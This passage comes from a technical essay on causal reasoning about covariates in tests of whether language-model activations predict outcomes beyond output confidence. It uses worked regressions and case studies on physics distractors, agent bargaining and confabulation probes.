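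Subhnil and colleagues did run a nested test with another baseline, a classifier using eleven features of the trace text, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks. Adding the probe's score raised the AUROC by 0.037 for the smaller model and 0.041 for the larger. All eleven describe text the model wrote, so the whole baseline is downstream of any internal feature present at the start.

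Another of their analyses tests whether the probe misses some kinds of failure more than others, and it includes a covariate with a misleading name. The researchers restarted the model from many points in each failed trace and recorded how often it succeeded. By this measure, some traces became unrecoverable partway through, while others could still have reached the right answer from every point tested. With four variables held fixed, the probe was more likely to rate the unrecoverable traces as correct, by 12.5 percentage points for the larger model and 3.7 for the smaller.

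One of the four variables is the "best reachable value at step 0", where step 0 is the problem before any reasoning. Despite its name, this is the highest success rate at step 0 or any later point in the trace, so it depends partly on what the model wrote after step 0. The success rate at step 0 alone would depend only on the problem and the model, like the pass rate in the table.

### Good, bad and neutral controls

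A reasonable first baseline includes every upstream covariate and excludes every downstream one, but both halves of this rule have exceptions. Cinelli and colleagues say that a set of controls for estimating a total effect must block every non-causal path between cause and outcome, leave the causal paths alone, and open no new non-causal path. The following cases adapt their examples, with a feature as the cause and the correctness of an answer as the outcome.

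| What the covariate does | Result of controlling for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lies on a path that links the feature and the outcome through a common cause | Removes bias | Prompt length, if hard questions tend to be longer and length affects the feature |
| Affects only the outcome | No bias, and often a more precise estimate | Random variation in how strictly graders mark |
| Affects the outcome only through a mediator, and does not affect the feature | No bias, and often a more precise estimate | A randomly chosen sampling temperature |
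| Affects the outcome only through the feature | No bias by itself, but less precision; in linear models, makes any remaining confounding worse | A random phrase in the prompt that changes only the feature |
| Shares one unmeasured cause with the feature and another with the outcome | Creates bias | An editor's tag that reflects both writing style, which affects the feature, and obscurity, which affects errors |
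| Is a mediator, or a consequence of one | Removes some or all of the effect | Logits, or text sampled from them |
| Is a consequence of the feature with no other link to the outcome | No bias, but less precision | An automatic warning that the model never sees |
| Is a consequence of both the feature and another cause of the outcome | Creates bias | Hedging, when both uncertainty and a medical topic trigger it |
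| Is a consequence of the outcome | Creates bias, except when testing for an effect of zero | A user's complaint about a wrong answer |

As the first row shows, a control need not be a direct cause of errors. Prompt length may have no effect on correctness, but if difficulty affects the feature through length, holding length fixed blocks that path. Controlling for the entire prompt would block every path from difficulty to the feature, since everything about the question reaches the model through the text. But because the text also determines the activations, a feature at the prompt's last token would no longer vary, and there would be nothing to compare. Researchers therefore have to control for summaries of the prompt that leave some variation in the feature.

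The automatic warning is the simplest example of a harmless post-treatment control. Suppose a monitoring program records a warning whenever the feature is strong, and neither the model nor the grader ever sees it. The feature causes the warning, which has no other connection with correctness. The back-door criterion, a traditional rule, excludes the warning because it excludes every consequence of the feature. The later adjustment criterion allows the warning because that criterion excludes only consequences of correctness itself or of variables on a causal path between the feature and correctness.

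A control that is harmless, in the sense that it leaves the causal estimate unbiased, can still make the activations look nearly redundant in a nested test. Suppose the feature has a correlation of 0.5 with a numerical outcome, and the strength of the warning has a correlation of 0.9 with the feature. In a linear regression on standardized variables, the coefficient on the feature is 0.5 whether or not the warning is included. But adding the feature increases R² by 0.25 when the baseline excludes the warning and by only 0.0475 when it includes it, because the warning alone explains 0.2025 of the variance.

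A post-treatment control can even help when the sample is selective. Suppose a researcher has only conversations that users reported, and that users report answers for two reasons: the model hedged, or the topic was difficult. Hedging comes from an uncertainty feature, while difficult topics lead to more errors. Looking only at reported conversations links the feature with the topic:

feature → hedging → report ← difficult topic → error

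Controlling for hedging blocks this path. Cinelli and colleagues show that, in a linear model with this structure, doing so recovers the full effect of the cause. This works only if hedging does not affect correctness and the two share no other cause, so it would fail for the model trained to hedge on medical questions.

User complaints are a narrower exception. If users complain only because an answer is wrong, complaints are a consequence of the outcome, and controlling for them distorts the estimate of the feature's effect. But if no confounder links the feature to errors, the control is still valid for testing whether the effect is zero, because a feature with no effect would remain unrelated to errors among answers with the same complaint status. This no longer holds if the feature also changes the tone of the response and users complain about the tone.

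Estimating a direct effect requires further care because the researcher deliberately holds a mediator fixed, in this case the logits. Question difficulty can affect both the logits and whether the answer is right. If the baseline omits difficulty, holding the logits fixed creates an association between the feature and difficulty, which biases the estimate of the direct effect. Cinelli and colleagues point out that the estimate of the total effect can still be unbiased if the researcher does not control for the logits and difficulty does not affect the feature.

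A mediator can cause trouble even when it isn't a collider. Shimokawa (2025), in *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation*, analyses linear models in which one intermediate variable affects both the mediator held fixed and the outcome. In a language model, an uncertainty feature might change an internal assessment of the candidate answers, and that assessment might affect both the stated confidence and the answer:

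feature → assessment → stated confidence

feature → assessment → answer

Controlling for stated confidence removes some of the effect that does not pass through it. Stated confidence also indicates what the assessment was, so holding it fixed removes part of the effect that runs directly from the assessment to the answer. Shimokawa shows that the coefficient has a clear causal meaning if the controls block two sets of back-door paths, which are paths that begin with an arrow into their starting variable. The first set runs from the feature to the outcome. The second runs to the outcome from each controlled mediator that the feature can still reach when the other controls are held fixed. In this example, the second requirement fails because the path from stated confidence back to the assessment and on to the answer stays open.

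## How outputs used as controls make activations look redundant

Some nested tests can only come out at zero. The clearest case has the next sampled token as its outcome and all the logits at that position in its baseline. The draw depends only on the logits L and the temperature T, a setting that controls how random the choice is. For any activations H, therefore,

P(token | L, H) = P(token | L) = softmax(L / T)

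Softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The test cannot distinguish a feature that determines which token the model writes from one that the model never uses. The same problem occurs whenever the baseline contains everything needed to calculate the outcome, as when the outcome is whether a response includes an apology and the baseline includes the response.

In practice, activations may still seem to add information beyond the outputs because the fitted predictors are imperfect. Vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens, so a classifier trained on all the logits from a few thousand cases will fit badly, and activations may make up for some of the error. A linear regression on raw logits has a similar problem because it cannot reproduce the curve of the softmax. Using the model's own probability for the token, rather than estimating one from the logits, avoids both problems.

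### Where the guarantee ends

Few studies put all the logits in the baseline. Most use a one-number summary such as entropy, which discards information that the activations may still contain. Suppose a model must reply "Yes" or "No", and a feature determines which reply is more likely. "Yes" has a probability of 0.9 when the feature is on and 0.1 when it is off. The entropy is 0.47 bits in both cases, so it doesn't help predict the reply. If the feature is on half the time, a predictor given only the entropy has a log-loss of 1 bit, and adding the feature lowers this to 0.47 bits. If the baseline included both logits, adding the feature would not lower the log-loss.

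The guarantee also fails for outcomes that come later than the logits in the baseline. Because later tokens also draw on activations stored at earlier positions, a feature at the end of the prompt can affect the tenth token of a response without changing the logits for the first:

feature → logits for the first token → first token → later text

feature → stored activations → later text

If a model starts nearly every answer with "The", the logits for that first token will be a poor guide to whether the answer is right, and activations from the same position could add a great deal. If the researcher instead takes the logits from the position where the model writes the answer itself, the baseline will already include much of the feature's effect. Changing only the token at which output confidence is measured can therefore considerably change how much the activations appear to add.

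### A worked example

A linear example shows how small the increment can get in cases where it isn't forced to be zero. Let F be a feature, L a one-number measure of the logits, and Y a numerical outcome:

L = 0.9F + noise

Y = 0.6L + 0.2F + noise

All three variables have variance 1, and the noise terms are independent of F and of each other. Raising F by one unit raises Y by 0.2 directly and by 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 through L, so the total effect is 0.74. F alone explains 0.74² = 0.548 of the variance in Y.

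L alone explains slightly more of the variance in Y than F alone does. Its correlation with Y is 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.78, so R²(L) is 0.6084. Adding F raises R² to 0.616, an increase of 0.0076, which is about 1/72 of what F explains alone.

To see where this number comes from, split F into the part that L predicts and a remainder r. Write ρ for the correlation between F and L, which is 0.9 here, and c for the direct effect, which is 0.2:

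F = ρL + r, where r has variance 1 − ρ² and is uncorrelated with L

Substituting this into the equation for Y gives

Y = (0.6 + cρ)L + c·r + noise

A predictor that already has L can account for the first term. Adding F lets it account for the second as well, whose variance is

increment = c²(1 − ρ²) = 0.2² × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.04 × 0.19 = 0.0076

The formula shows two losses. The first factor contains only the direct effect, so it omits the 0.54 that passes through L. The second factor keeps only the variation in F among cases with the same value of L, which is 19% of the original. Estimating an effect requires some of this variation, a condition known as overlap, and controlling for a covariate that the feature strongly influences leaves little of it.

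The total effect can stay the same while the increment changes a lot. In the table, F always has a total effect of 0.74 and a correlation of 0.9 with L, and only the route of the effect differs.

| Route of the effect | Effect of L on Y | Direct effect of F | R² from F alone | R² from L alone | Increment from adding F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All through L | 0.822 | 0 | 0.548 | 0.676 | 0 |
| Mostly through L | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.548 | 0.608 | 0.0076 |
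| All direct | 0 | 0.74 | 0.548 | 0.444 | 0.104 |

In the first row, the direct effect is zero, so the increment is zero however large the total effect is. In the last row, L, like the automatic warning that the model never sees, has no effect on Y, but including L reduces what F adds from 0.548 to 0.104.

A small sample makes F look even more redundant. With 135 cases, the standard error of F's coefficient in the regression that includes L is about 0.12, so 95% of estimates would fall between roughly −0.04 and 0.44, around the true value of 0.2. A typical study of this size would find no significant contribution from F. If the regression left out L, F's total effect of 0.74 would be almost 13 standard errors from zero in the same sample. Detecting the direct effect in four studies out of five would take about 400 cases for a single known feature, and more for a probe that has to find the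 feature among thousands of activation dimensions.

The increment also depends on how precisely the researcher measures the mediator. Suppose the baseline contains the model's stated confidence instead of L, and stated confidence has a correlation of 0.8 with L and is otherwise noise. R² from stated confidence alone is 0.389. Adding F raises it to 0.565, an increment of 0.175 instead of the 0.0076 obtained with L in the baseline, although the model has not changed. The coefficient on F is now 0.60, between the direct effect of 0.2 and the total effect of 0.74. A researcher who adds more output measures to strengthen the baseline will usually measure the mediator better, which pushes the increment back down towards 0.0076.

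The regression coefficients are more informative than the increment in this example. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the Baron–Kenny method, which fits one regression for the mediator and another for the outcome. The coefficient on F in the outcome regression, 0.2, estimates the direct effect, and the product of the other two coefficients, 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, estimates the indirect effect. The coefficient on F falls by the same amount, from 0.74 to 0.2, when L is added to the regression. Reporting F's coefficients with and without L would show that most of the effect passes through L, whereas the increment alone suggests that F hardly matters. This reading assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both L and Y, but question difficulty often does.

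### Adjusting for a variable that the treatment has changed

Statisticians knew about this problem long before language models. *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives the usual rule of thumb, which is not to condition on a post-treatment variable when estimating an average effect. It explains the rule with an argument from Frangakis and Rubin that comparing treated and control cases with the same value of such a variable means comparing different kinds of cases, even in a randomized experiment. For example, if a treatment keeps weaker patients alive, the treated survivors will be weaker on average than the survivors in the control group, so comparing survivors makes the treatment look worse than it is.

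The same thing can happen with output confidence. Suppose a researcher switches an uncertainty feature on or off at random, and that it lowers both confidence and accuracy on every question:

| Question | Confidence, feature off | Accuracy, feature off | Confidence, feature on | Accuracy, feature on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 90% | 0.7 | 80% |
| Hard | 0.7 | 80% | 0.5 | 70% |

The feature lowers accuracy by ten percentage points on both easy and hard questions, but matching on confidence hides the whole effect. Among answers given with a confidence of 0.7, accuracy is 80% whether the feature is on or off, because these answers are to easy questions when it is on and to hard questions when it is off.

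The textbook supports its rule of thumb by citing Rosenbaum (1984), *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable*, but Rosenbaum's conclusion is less strict. He writes that for observational studies "no single course of action is appropriate". The estimate can be biased whether researchers adjust only for variables measured before the treatment or for post-treatment variables as well.

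Rosenbaum gives two circumstances in which adjusting for a post-treatment variable may be advisable. One is when the variable is a plausible stand-in for an earlier, unrecorded variable that clearly matters. For example, he uses test scores from the second year of high school in place of scores from before high school. Output confidence would similarly stand in for question difficulty.

Adjusting for a post-treatment variable may also help when the treated and control groups differ substantially on it, even though the treatment should not have affected it much. Suppose a researcher has matched questions on topic and length, but responses with a strong uncertainty feature still contain computer code far more often. Uncertainty seems unlikely to make a model write code, so the difference probably comes from the questions, and adjusting for the presence of code might remove it.

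In both circumstances, Rosenbaum says that researchers typically need to check how their conclusions change under a range of plausible assumptions about the treatment's effect on the adjusted variable. In the linear example, suppose that some of the 0.9 correlation between F and L comes from difficulty, and that difficulty affects Y only through L. If a is F's true effect on L, the total effect of F is 0.2 + 0.6a. This total is 0.2 if the whole correlation comes from difficulty, 0.47 if half of it does, and 0.74 if none does. The increment is 0.0076 in all three cases, so readers learn much more from the range of total effects than from the increment alone.

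### Irrelevant details in physics problems

Mishra and colleagues ran a nested test whose baseline included part of the outcome's own calculation. Their benchmark, DECOY, contains 155 families of physics problems, each with four prompts that differ only in one detail irrelevant to the answer. In one family, the task is to find an object's kinetic energy, and the prompt gives the laboratory's floor area as 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered all four versions correctly, but the log-probability it assigned to the correct answer fell by 1.03 between the first version and the last.

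For 140 of the 155 families, a computer algebra system solves the physical law for the answer and checks that the irrelevant quantity does not appear in the solution. That quantity is an unrelated variable, such as a temperature, in 35 of these families and a distractor with the same units as the answer in the other 105. The remaining 15 families restate a given quantity in equivalent units, such as 200 W and 0.2 kW, and the system checks that the conversion is exact. A change in the model's confidence therefore cannot reflect a change in the correct answer.

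The label comes from the log-probability of the certified answer. Mishra and colleagues took one prompt in each family as the base and found the largest drop from it to any of the other three. They called the family sensitive if the drop was at least 0.5, which cuts the probability by a factor of about 1.65. They fixed this threshold before training any probe. Of the 140 families they labelled, 70 were sensitive for Qwen and 32 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The largest drops tended to occur when a distractor nearly matched the answer. In one problem with a correct torque of 6.928 N·m, changing an irrelevant torque from 3.5 to 6.9 N·m lowered the log-probability by 10.03.

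The main probe read Qwen's activations at layer 18 and the last token of the prompt, averaged over the four prompts in a family. Mishra and colleagues tested it on 135 families, training on 134 and scoring the one left out each time. These are the main results:

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 0.760 |
| Classifier on next-token entropy | 0.727 |
| Nine covariates without activations | 0.705 |
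| The same nine covariates plus activations | 0.772 |
| Classifier on the words of the prompt | 0.651 |

The probe's lead over entropy was 0.033 (95% interval −0.074 to 0.141). In the nested test, adding activations to the nine covariates raised the AUROC by 0.067 (interval −0.001 to 0.137). Both intervals include zero, and Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is too small to settle differences of 0.03 to 0.05 from the entropy classifier.

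The nine covariates include entropy, yet together they did worse than entropy alone. With so few families, the extra covariates probably added more noise than information. Some of the 0.067 gain over the nine covariates may come from this weak baseline, since the gain over entropy alone is only 0.045. The researchers chose layer 18 because it gave the best result of the 28 layers, and they did not adjust the intervals for that choice.

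A more basic problem is that another of the nine covariates is the mean log-probability of the correct answer. The label is a calculation from four such log-probabilities:

activations → logits → answer log-probabilities → label

If the baseline had included all four outputs separately, a suitable predictor could have computed every label exactly, and the activations would have added nothing. A single mean omits the differences between prompts, so the activations can still improve prediction. How much they can improve it depends on how the researchers summarized the outputs, so even a precise estimate of the improvement would be weak evidence of how much the activations contribute to sensitivity.

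The covariate is also hard to justify for monitoring because calculating it requires the correct answer, which a monitor would not have when deciding whether to trust the model. Entropy, by contrast, is available from the same run as the activations, and a classifier on it that needs little compute did about as well as the probe. Mishra and colleagues take the similar scores as a sign that the layer-18 activations already contain much of the information that will appear in the next-token distribution. One would expect this if the logits carry the feature's effect.

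An intervention gave a much clearer result. The researchers disabled four attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, at layer 16 of Qwen on 20 strongly sensitive families with same-units distractors. They measured recovery, the reduction in the log-probability drop divided by the drop's original size, so a recovery of 1 means the drop disappeared. Mean recovery was 1.870 (interval 1.560 to 2.198), so the model typically became more confident with the distractor than with the base prompt. With each family's recovery capped at 1, the mean was 0.969. Head 11 accounted for nearly all of the recovery.

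Several controls make general damage an unlikely explanation. Random changes of the same size gave a mean recovery of 0.021, and accuracy on 40 other families changed only from 0.700 to 0.713. But disabling heads at layer 10 gave a recovery of 0.374, and inserting activations from an insensitive family gave 0.590, so part of the recovery is not specific to the four heads. The result also held for five families with unrelated variables, but four of the five families with equivalent units recovered by less than 0.35. The same method had no reliable effect in Llama or in a third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

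The knockout shows that Qwen's internal computation contributes to this behaviour on many of the problems, which the nested test could not establish. It does not show that the feature the probe reads is responsible. When Mishra and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations of 30 stable families, only 37% became sensitive, even at twice the probe's normal scale. The disabled heads may therefore influence the log-probabilities largely through activity that the probe does not detect.

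### Predicting another agent's decisions

The problem goes away when the outputs in the baseline cannot affect the outcome. In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) studied AI agents that bargain over how to divide a sum of money or negotiate the price of an item, and tried to predict whether an agent would accept an offer. They had a small language model, called an Observer, read the public state of the game and the conversation so far, then gave its activations to a separate predictor. They trained this predictor on games between 13 agents built on different language models, and tested it on agents that students had built at a hackathon. For each student agent, the predictor also had 16 of that agent's earlier games.

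The Observer's logits give a probability that the agent will accept. With Gemma-2-2B as the Observer, Shapira and colleagues compared predictors with and without this probability:

| Inputs to the predictor | AUROC, bargaining | AUROC, negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Game state | 0.756 | 0.827 |
| Game state and Gemma's probability | 0.767 | 0.831 |
| Game state and Gemma's activations | 0.793 | 0.838 |
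| All three | 0.791 | 0.835 |

Adding activations to a baseline of the game state and Gemma's probability raised the AUROC by 0.024 in bargaining, where each score has a standard error of just under 0.01. The gain in negotiation was 0.004, well within the standard errors. Adding the probability last, after the game state and activations, did not raise the AUROC in either game. In bargaining, then, the activations held all the useful information in Gemma's own prediction and some that it lacked.

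Gemma's probability is downstream of its activations, just as entropy is in the physics study. But it is not a mediator here, because Gemma only watches the game:

game and conversation → Gemma's activations → Gemma's probability

game and conversation → agent's decision

The activations have no effect on the decision, so including the probability does not remove any such effect. For the same reason, the gain of 0.024 is evidence about what Gemma's activations encode, not about why the agents accept offers.

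The size of the gain may also depend on the choice of Observer. Used directly as a prediction, Gemma's probability had an AUROC of only 0.548 in bargaining and 0.403, worse than chance, in negotiation. Another small model, Qwen3-1.7B, reached 0.717 in negotiation, so its probability would likely be a stronger baseline there, but Shapira and colleagues report the full nested comparison only for Gemma.

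## How controls can leave confounding in place or create it

In the last section, including outputs in the baseline hid real effects. The wrong baseline can also give activations a positive increment when the feature has no effect on the outcome. This can happen when the baseline measures a confounder badly or contains a variable that both the feature and something else have changed.

### Difficulty measured with noise

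Suppose that difficult questions do three things: they flatten the model's output probabilities, activate a feature, and lead to errors. The feature itself plays no part in the errors. Let U be difficulty, B how uncertain the outputs look (the reverse of output confidence), F the feature, and Y a numerical measure of how wrong the answer is:

B = U + e

F = U + v

Y = U + n

U and the noise terms e, v and n are independent and have variance 1. B alone gives an R² of 0.25, and adding F raises it to 0.333. B and F measure difficulty with separate errors, so weighting each by 1/3 estimates difficulty better than using either one alone. If the baseline contained U itself, R² would be 0.5 and F would add nothing.

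In practice, output confidence is a noisy measure of difficulty because it also depends on other things, such as how many ways there are to phrase the same answer. Activations, with thousands of numbers at each site, may well measure difficulty more precisely. If F equalled U exactly, the increment would be 0.25 instead of 0.083, and the feature would still have no effect on errors. Either increment is useful to someone who only wants to predict errors, but neither is evidence that the feature does something difficulty doesn't explain.

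Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, examine the same mistake in claims that one measure predicts an outcome over and above others, known as incremental validity. They simulated 120 summer days on which heat raised both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49, which fell to −0.02 after controlling for the recorded temperature. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt left a correlation of 0.33. The ratings had a reliability of 0.40, meaning that 40% of their variance reflected the true temperature. In 92% of 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, ice cream sales appeared to predict deaths beyond what the heat ratings predicted.

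Larger samples make this worse. A test at the usual threshold should give a false positive 5% of the time. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that with a reliability of 0.4, the rate is 20% for 120 cases and correlations of 0.5, and 76% for 30,000 cases and correlations of only 0.2. With a reliability of 0.8, the rate in the larger sample is still 25%. In the example above, F's coefficient of 1/3 is about 3.5 standard errors from zero with 100 questions and about 11 with 1,000.

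More data narrows the interval around the increment and helps researchers fit a probe with many dimensions or a baseline with many text features. But as the sample grows, the increment in this example approaches 0.083 rather than zero. Measuring difficulty better would reduce it. If B had a reliability of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the increment would be 0.017.

Westfall and Yarkoni also find that false positives are most common at moderate reliability, typically between 0.3 and 0.7. When every predictor is very noisy, a study can hardly detect any effect, including a spurious one. In a nested test, a very poor measure of difficulty may not reduce false positives in this way, because the probe can still be precise.

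Their remedy is structural equation modelling, which treats the confounder as unobserved and models the measurement error explicitly. It can also show how reliable a control would have to be for a conclusion to hold. For a single linear control, the calculation is short. F's association with Y disappears after correcting for noise in B if the reliability of B is

r(B, F) × r(B, Y) / r(F, Y)

where each r is a correlation. All three correlations are 0.5 in the example, so the critical reliability is also 0.5, which is B's true reliability. A researcher with good grounds for thinking that B was more reliable than this could argue that F predicts something beyond difficulty. The argument also requires B's noise to be unrelated to F and Y, and difficulty to be the only confounder.

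### Output confidence as a collider

Now suppose that F is a feature for a cautious tone. A system prompt switches it on without regard to how hard the question is, and it flattens the output probabilities without making the answer any more or less accurate. Difficulty flattens them too. With L as the uncertainty of the outputs, and with F, U, e and n independent and of variance 1:

L = F + U + e

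Y = U + n

The tone feature, F, does not predict errors, Y, on its own. Output uncertainty, L, alone gives an R² of 0.167 because it partly reflects question difficulty, U. Adding F raises the R² to 0.25, with a coefficient of −0.5 on F. This happens because L − F = U + e, so subtracting F from L leaves a cleaner measure of difficulty. Among answers with equally uncertain outputs, a strong tone feature means that the question was probably easier, so the feature seems to protect against errors.

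| | Noisy measure of difficulty (B) | Collider (L) |
|---|---|---|
| R² from F alone | 0.25 | 0 |
| R² from the baseline | 0.25 | 0.167 |
| R² from both | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| Increment | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Coefficient on F alone | 0.5 | 0 |
| Coefficient on F given the baseline | 0.33 | −0.5 |

Both increments are 1/12, so anyone who adds activations as a block and reports only the gain in R² would see the same result in both cases. The coefficients are more informative, but they don't identify the causal structure either. A feature that reduced errors directly and increased them by the same amount through L could also have a coefficient of zero alone and −0.5 given L.

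For binary variables, the size and sign of collider bias depend on the value at which the common effect is held. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2018), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, derive the association that this creates between two unrelated causes. The association is negative for at least one of the effect's two values if both causes make the effect more likely, and positive for at least one if one cause makes it more likely and the other makes it less likely.

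Suppose the model hedges on 10% of answers when the uncertainty feature is inactive and the topic isn't medical, 30% when only the feature is active or only the topic is medical, and 90% when the feature is active and the topic is medical. Each cause triples the rate of hedging whether or not the other is present, and Nguyen and colleagues' formula gives no association between feature and topic among the hedged answers. But among the unhedged answers, the odds ratio is (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.7) = 0.18, a strong negative association that a researcher who checked only the hedged answers would miss.

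### Confabulation and refusal in small models

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, used a baseline with an explicit but coarse measure of difficulty. Kazei tested whether activations predict that a model will answer correctly, refuse, or confabulate (give a confident wrong answer). The benchmark, ConfabQA, has 784 factual questions on science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 296 concern facts from before the model's training cutoff (143 well-known and 153 obscure), and 488 concern later events. The main model, Qwen3-1.7B, correctly answered 62.2% of the questions on well-known facts, 33.3% of those on obscure facts and 19.5% of those on later events.

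The probes read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins. Kazei compared them with four classifiers that had no access to activations. One used the words of the question, and another used simple measurements such as its length and any year it mentions. The third added the subject area to those measurements, and the fourth also added the category. Each predictor learned from four fifths of the questions and was tested on the remaining fifth, in rotation. These are the results for correctness, with the best of the four classifiers as the baseline:

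| Questions | Baseline accuracy | Probe accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 784 | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| 296 from before the cutoff | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| 153 obscure | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |

The usual benchmark, always guessing the more common outcome, is right 70.0% of the time on the full set. The probe would have beaten it by 12.4 points, but most of that lead could be achieved using the question alone. The three differences in the table are no larger than the typical variation between folds, which was 3 to 6 points. The probe also had an advantage because its layer was the best of 29.

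The folds had similar proportions of correct answers, but Kazei did not keep questions from the same template in the same fold, so near-duplicate questions could appear in both the training and test data. Kazei argues that this helps the text classifiers at least as much as the probe, but did not test this claim.

The category label is an annotator's expectation of how hard a question will be, so the feature cannot have changed it. Adding the label raised the baseline on the full set from 77.9% to 80.0%, which cut the probe's lead from 4.5 points to 2.4. Controlling for category removes differences in difficulty between categories but not within them, and one obscure fact can be much harder than another. The category is therefore a noisy measure, like B, and some or all of the remaining 2.4 points could come from activations that track difficulty more finely. This reading fits Kazei's intervention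 on Qwen, in which the strongest push along the probe's correctness direction turned 17% of 30 wrong answers into right ones, and an equally strong push in the opposite direction corrected the same share.

These small differences are the probe's performance minus the baseline's, so they don't measure what the probe would add to the baseline. Hewitt and colleagues replaced this kind of subtraction with conditional probing. A predictor using both sources might beat the baseline even on the obscure questions, where the probe alone did worse.

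The small differences also do not carry over to every model and dataset. On balanced samples from two public sets of factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, the probe on Llama 3.2 3B beat the best baseline by 24.9 and 21.3 points, while the probe on Qwen3-1.7B beat it by 4.4 and 9.6. Llama refuses often, and its refusals count as not correct, but leaving them out only reduced its leads to 20.8 and 17.7 points. Kazei suggests that Llama's training to refuse questions it would get wrong gave it a richer internal signal of correctness.

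That may be so, but a noisy baseline could also contribute to a lead of this size. A classifier trained on the words of a few hundred questions can hardly learn how famous each subject is, while Llama's activations may well encode how familiar a name is. A familiarity signal would also work across datasets, as Llama's probe did. Without refitting, the probe kept 81% of its lead over guessing the more common outcome. The PopQA and TriviaQA results are strong evidence that Llama's activations contain information those baselines miss, but much weaker evidence that the feature being read helps Llama answer correctly.

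Kazei's comparison of refusals with wrong answers raises a collider problem, because it leaves out the correct answers. Failing to answer correctly has two causes here:

refusal → no correct answer ← ignorance

Even if refusal and ignorance were unrelated across all questions, using only wrong answers as controls would make them correlated in the sample. The model got every question it answered in the sample wrong, while it might have answered some of the refused ones correctly. A probe that detected only knowledge would then seem to predict refusal.

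The bias is probably small in this case. When Kazei pushed the activations for 30 refused questions strongly away from refusal, Qwen answered 23 wrongly and still refused 5, so very few of the refusals had concealed a correct answer. The probe beat the best baseline by 7.4 points on this comparison. When the activations for 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly were pushed towards refusal, 97% of the new responses opened with typical refusal wording, but only 30% were refusals.

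### When including and dropping both fail

When output confidence reflects both difficulty and the feature, neither including it nor dropping it is safe, as an example without measurement noise shows. U, v and n are again independent with variance 1, and the feature now has a true effect of 0.5 on errors:

F = U + v

L = U + 0.5F

Y = U + 0.5F + n

Leaving L out gives F a coefficient of 1.0, twice the true effect, because its coefficient then also includes the effect of difficulty. Including L gives F a coefficient of zero and an increment of zero, because L already contains everything that predicts Y. The right control is U, the value L would have had if the feature had been off, and controlling for it gives F the true effect of 0.5.

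Economists call such a variable a bad control. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (Caetano, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) studies bad controls in designs that compare how an outcome changes over time in a treated and an untreated group. Their example is the effect of job loss on earnings. Earnings grow at different rates in different occupations, so it makes sense to compare workers in similar occupations. But people who lose a job may move to a different occupation, so their current occupation is partly a result of the treatment.

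The design relies on parallel trends, the assumption that similar workers in the two groups would have had the same average change in earnings if nobody had lost a job. If "similar" includes occupation, the average effect on the treated workers is

E[ΔY | D = 1] − E[m₀(X(0), X_before, Z) | D = 1]

ΔY is the change in earnings, D = 1 marks workers who lost a job, and m₀ is the average change among untreated workers with the given covariates. X(0) is the occupation a worker would have had without the job loss, X_before is the worker's earlier occupation, and Z stands for other covariates such as age. Nobody observes X(0) for the workers who lost a job.

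Including the current occupation uses the observed X in place of X(0), which is generally right only if job loss did not change occupations. Dropping occupation, as is usually advised, replaces the second term with an average that depends on Z alone, which is generally right only if occupation never mattered for the trend. Caetano and colleagues point out that either condition would mean occupation was not a bad control. When it is a bad control, then, both including it and dropping it generally leave bias.

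They propose two ways to recover what is missing. The simpler one is to control for the earlier occupation and leave out the current one. This works if, had nobody lost a job, workers in both groups with the same earlier occupation and other covariates would have gone on to similar occupations. It also works if the later occupation would have added no information about the trend in earnings.

The other proposal allows further variables, such as earlier earnings, to affect which occupation a worker moves into. It first treats occupation as an outcome, using non-displaced workers with the same history to estimate which occupations the displaced workers would have held if they had not lost their jobs. It then averages the non-displaced workers' earnings growth over those occupations. This requires measuring whatever influences both job loss and later occupation.

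Caetano and colleagues applied these methods to 3,231 American workers, 748 of whom lost a job between 1994 and 2002. They scored each occupation by its typical wage. Job loss moved people into occupations that paid about 2.6% less and, in the main estimate, reduced their earnings by about 7%. When the same estimator simply included or dropped the occupation score, the estimated effects on earnings were only 3–4% smaller in relative terms. Older regression methods gave effects about 40% larger, but they differ in other ways too, so the bad control cannot account for the whole gap.

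The estimates with and without the score were closer to each other than to the main estimate. Caetano and colleagues note that both versions of an analysis can be wrong in the same direction, though researchers often run both and take agreement as reassurance. The same could be true of a study of activations that reports similar results with and without controlling for output confidence.

The two biases arise just as easily in data from a single point in time, but the proposed remedies need measurements from before the treatment. A test that takes one reading per question, at one site, has no such measurements. If a feature appears partway through a response, output confidence from before that point could serve the same purpose as the earlier occupation. Restarting the model before and after that point, as Subhnil and colleagues did with failed reasoning, and comparing the success rates could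 give the change in the outcome. If the question triggers the feature, there is no earlier output to measure, so any control for difficulty has to come from outside that run.

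## Choosing covariates fixed before the feature acts

The feature cannot influence a covariate whose value was fixed before the feature appeared. Researchers can find such covariates in the prompt, in the results of people or other models that attempted the same question, and in the model's own activations before it starts to write. Published tests seldom include them. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) reviews studies that predict the outcome of a model's reasoning from its activations. Most of the positive results in those studies do not control for problem difficulty, and the rest control for it only partially. Other work has decoded difficulty from activations, so a probe trained on outcomes could be detecting little besides difficulty.

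### Facts about the prompt

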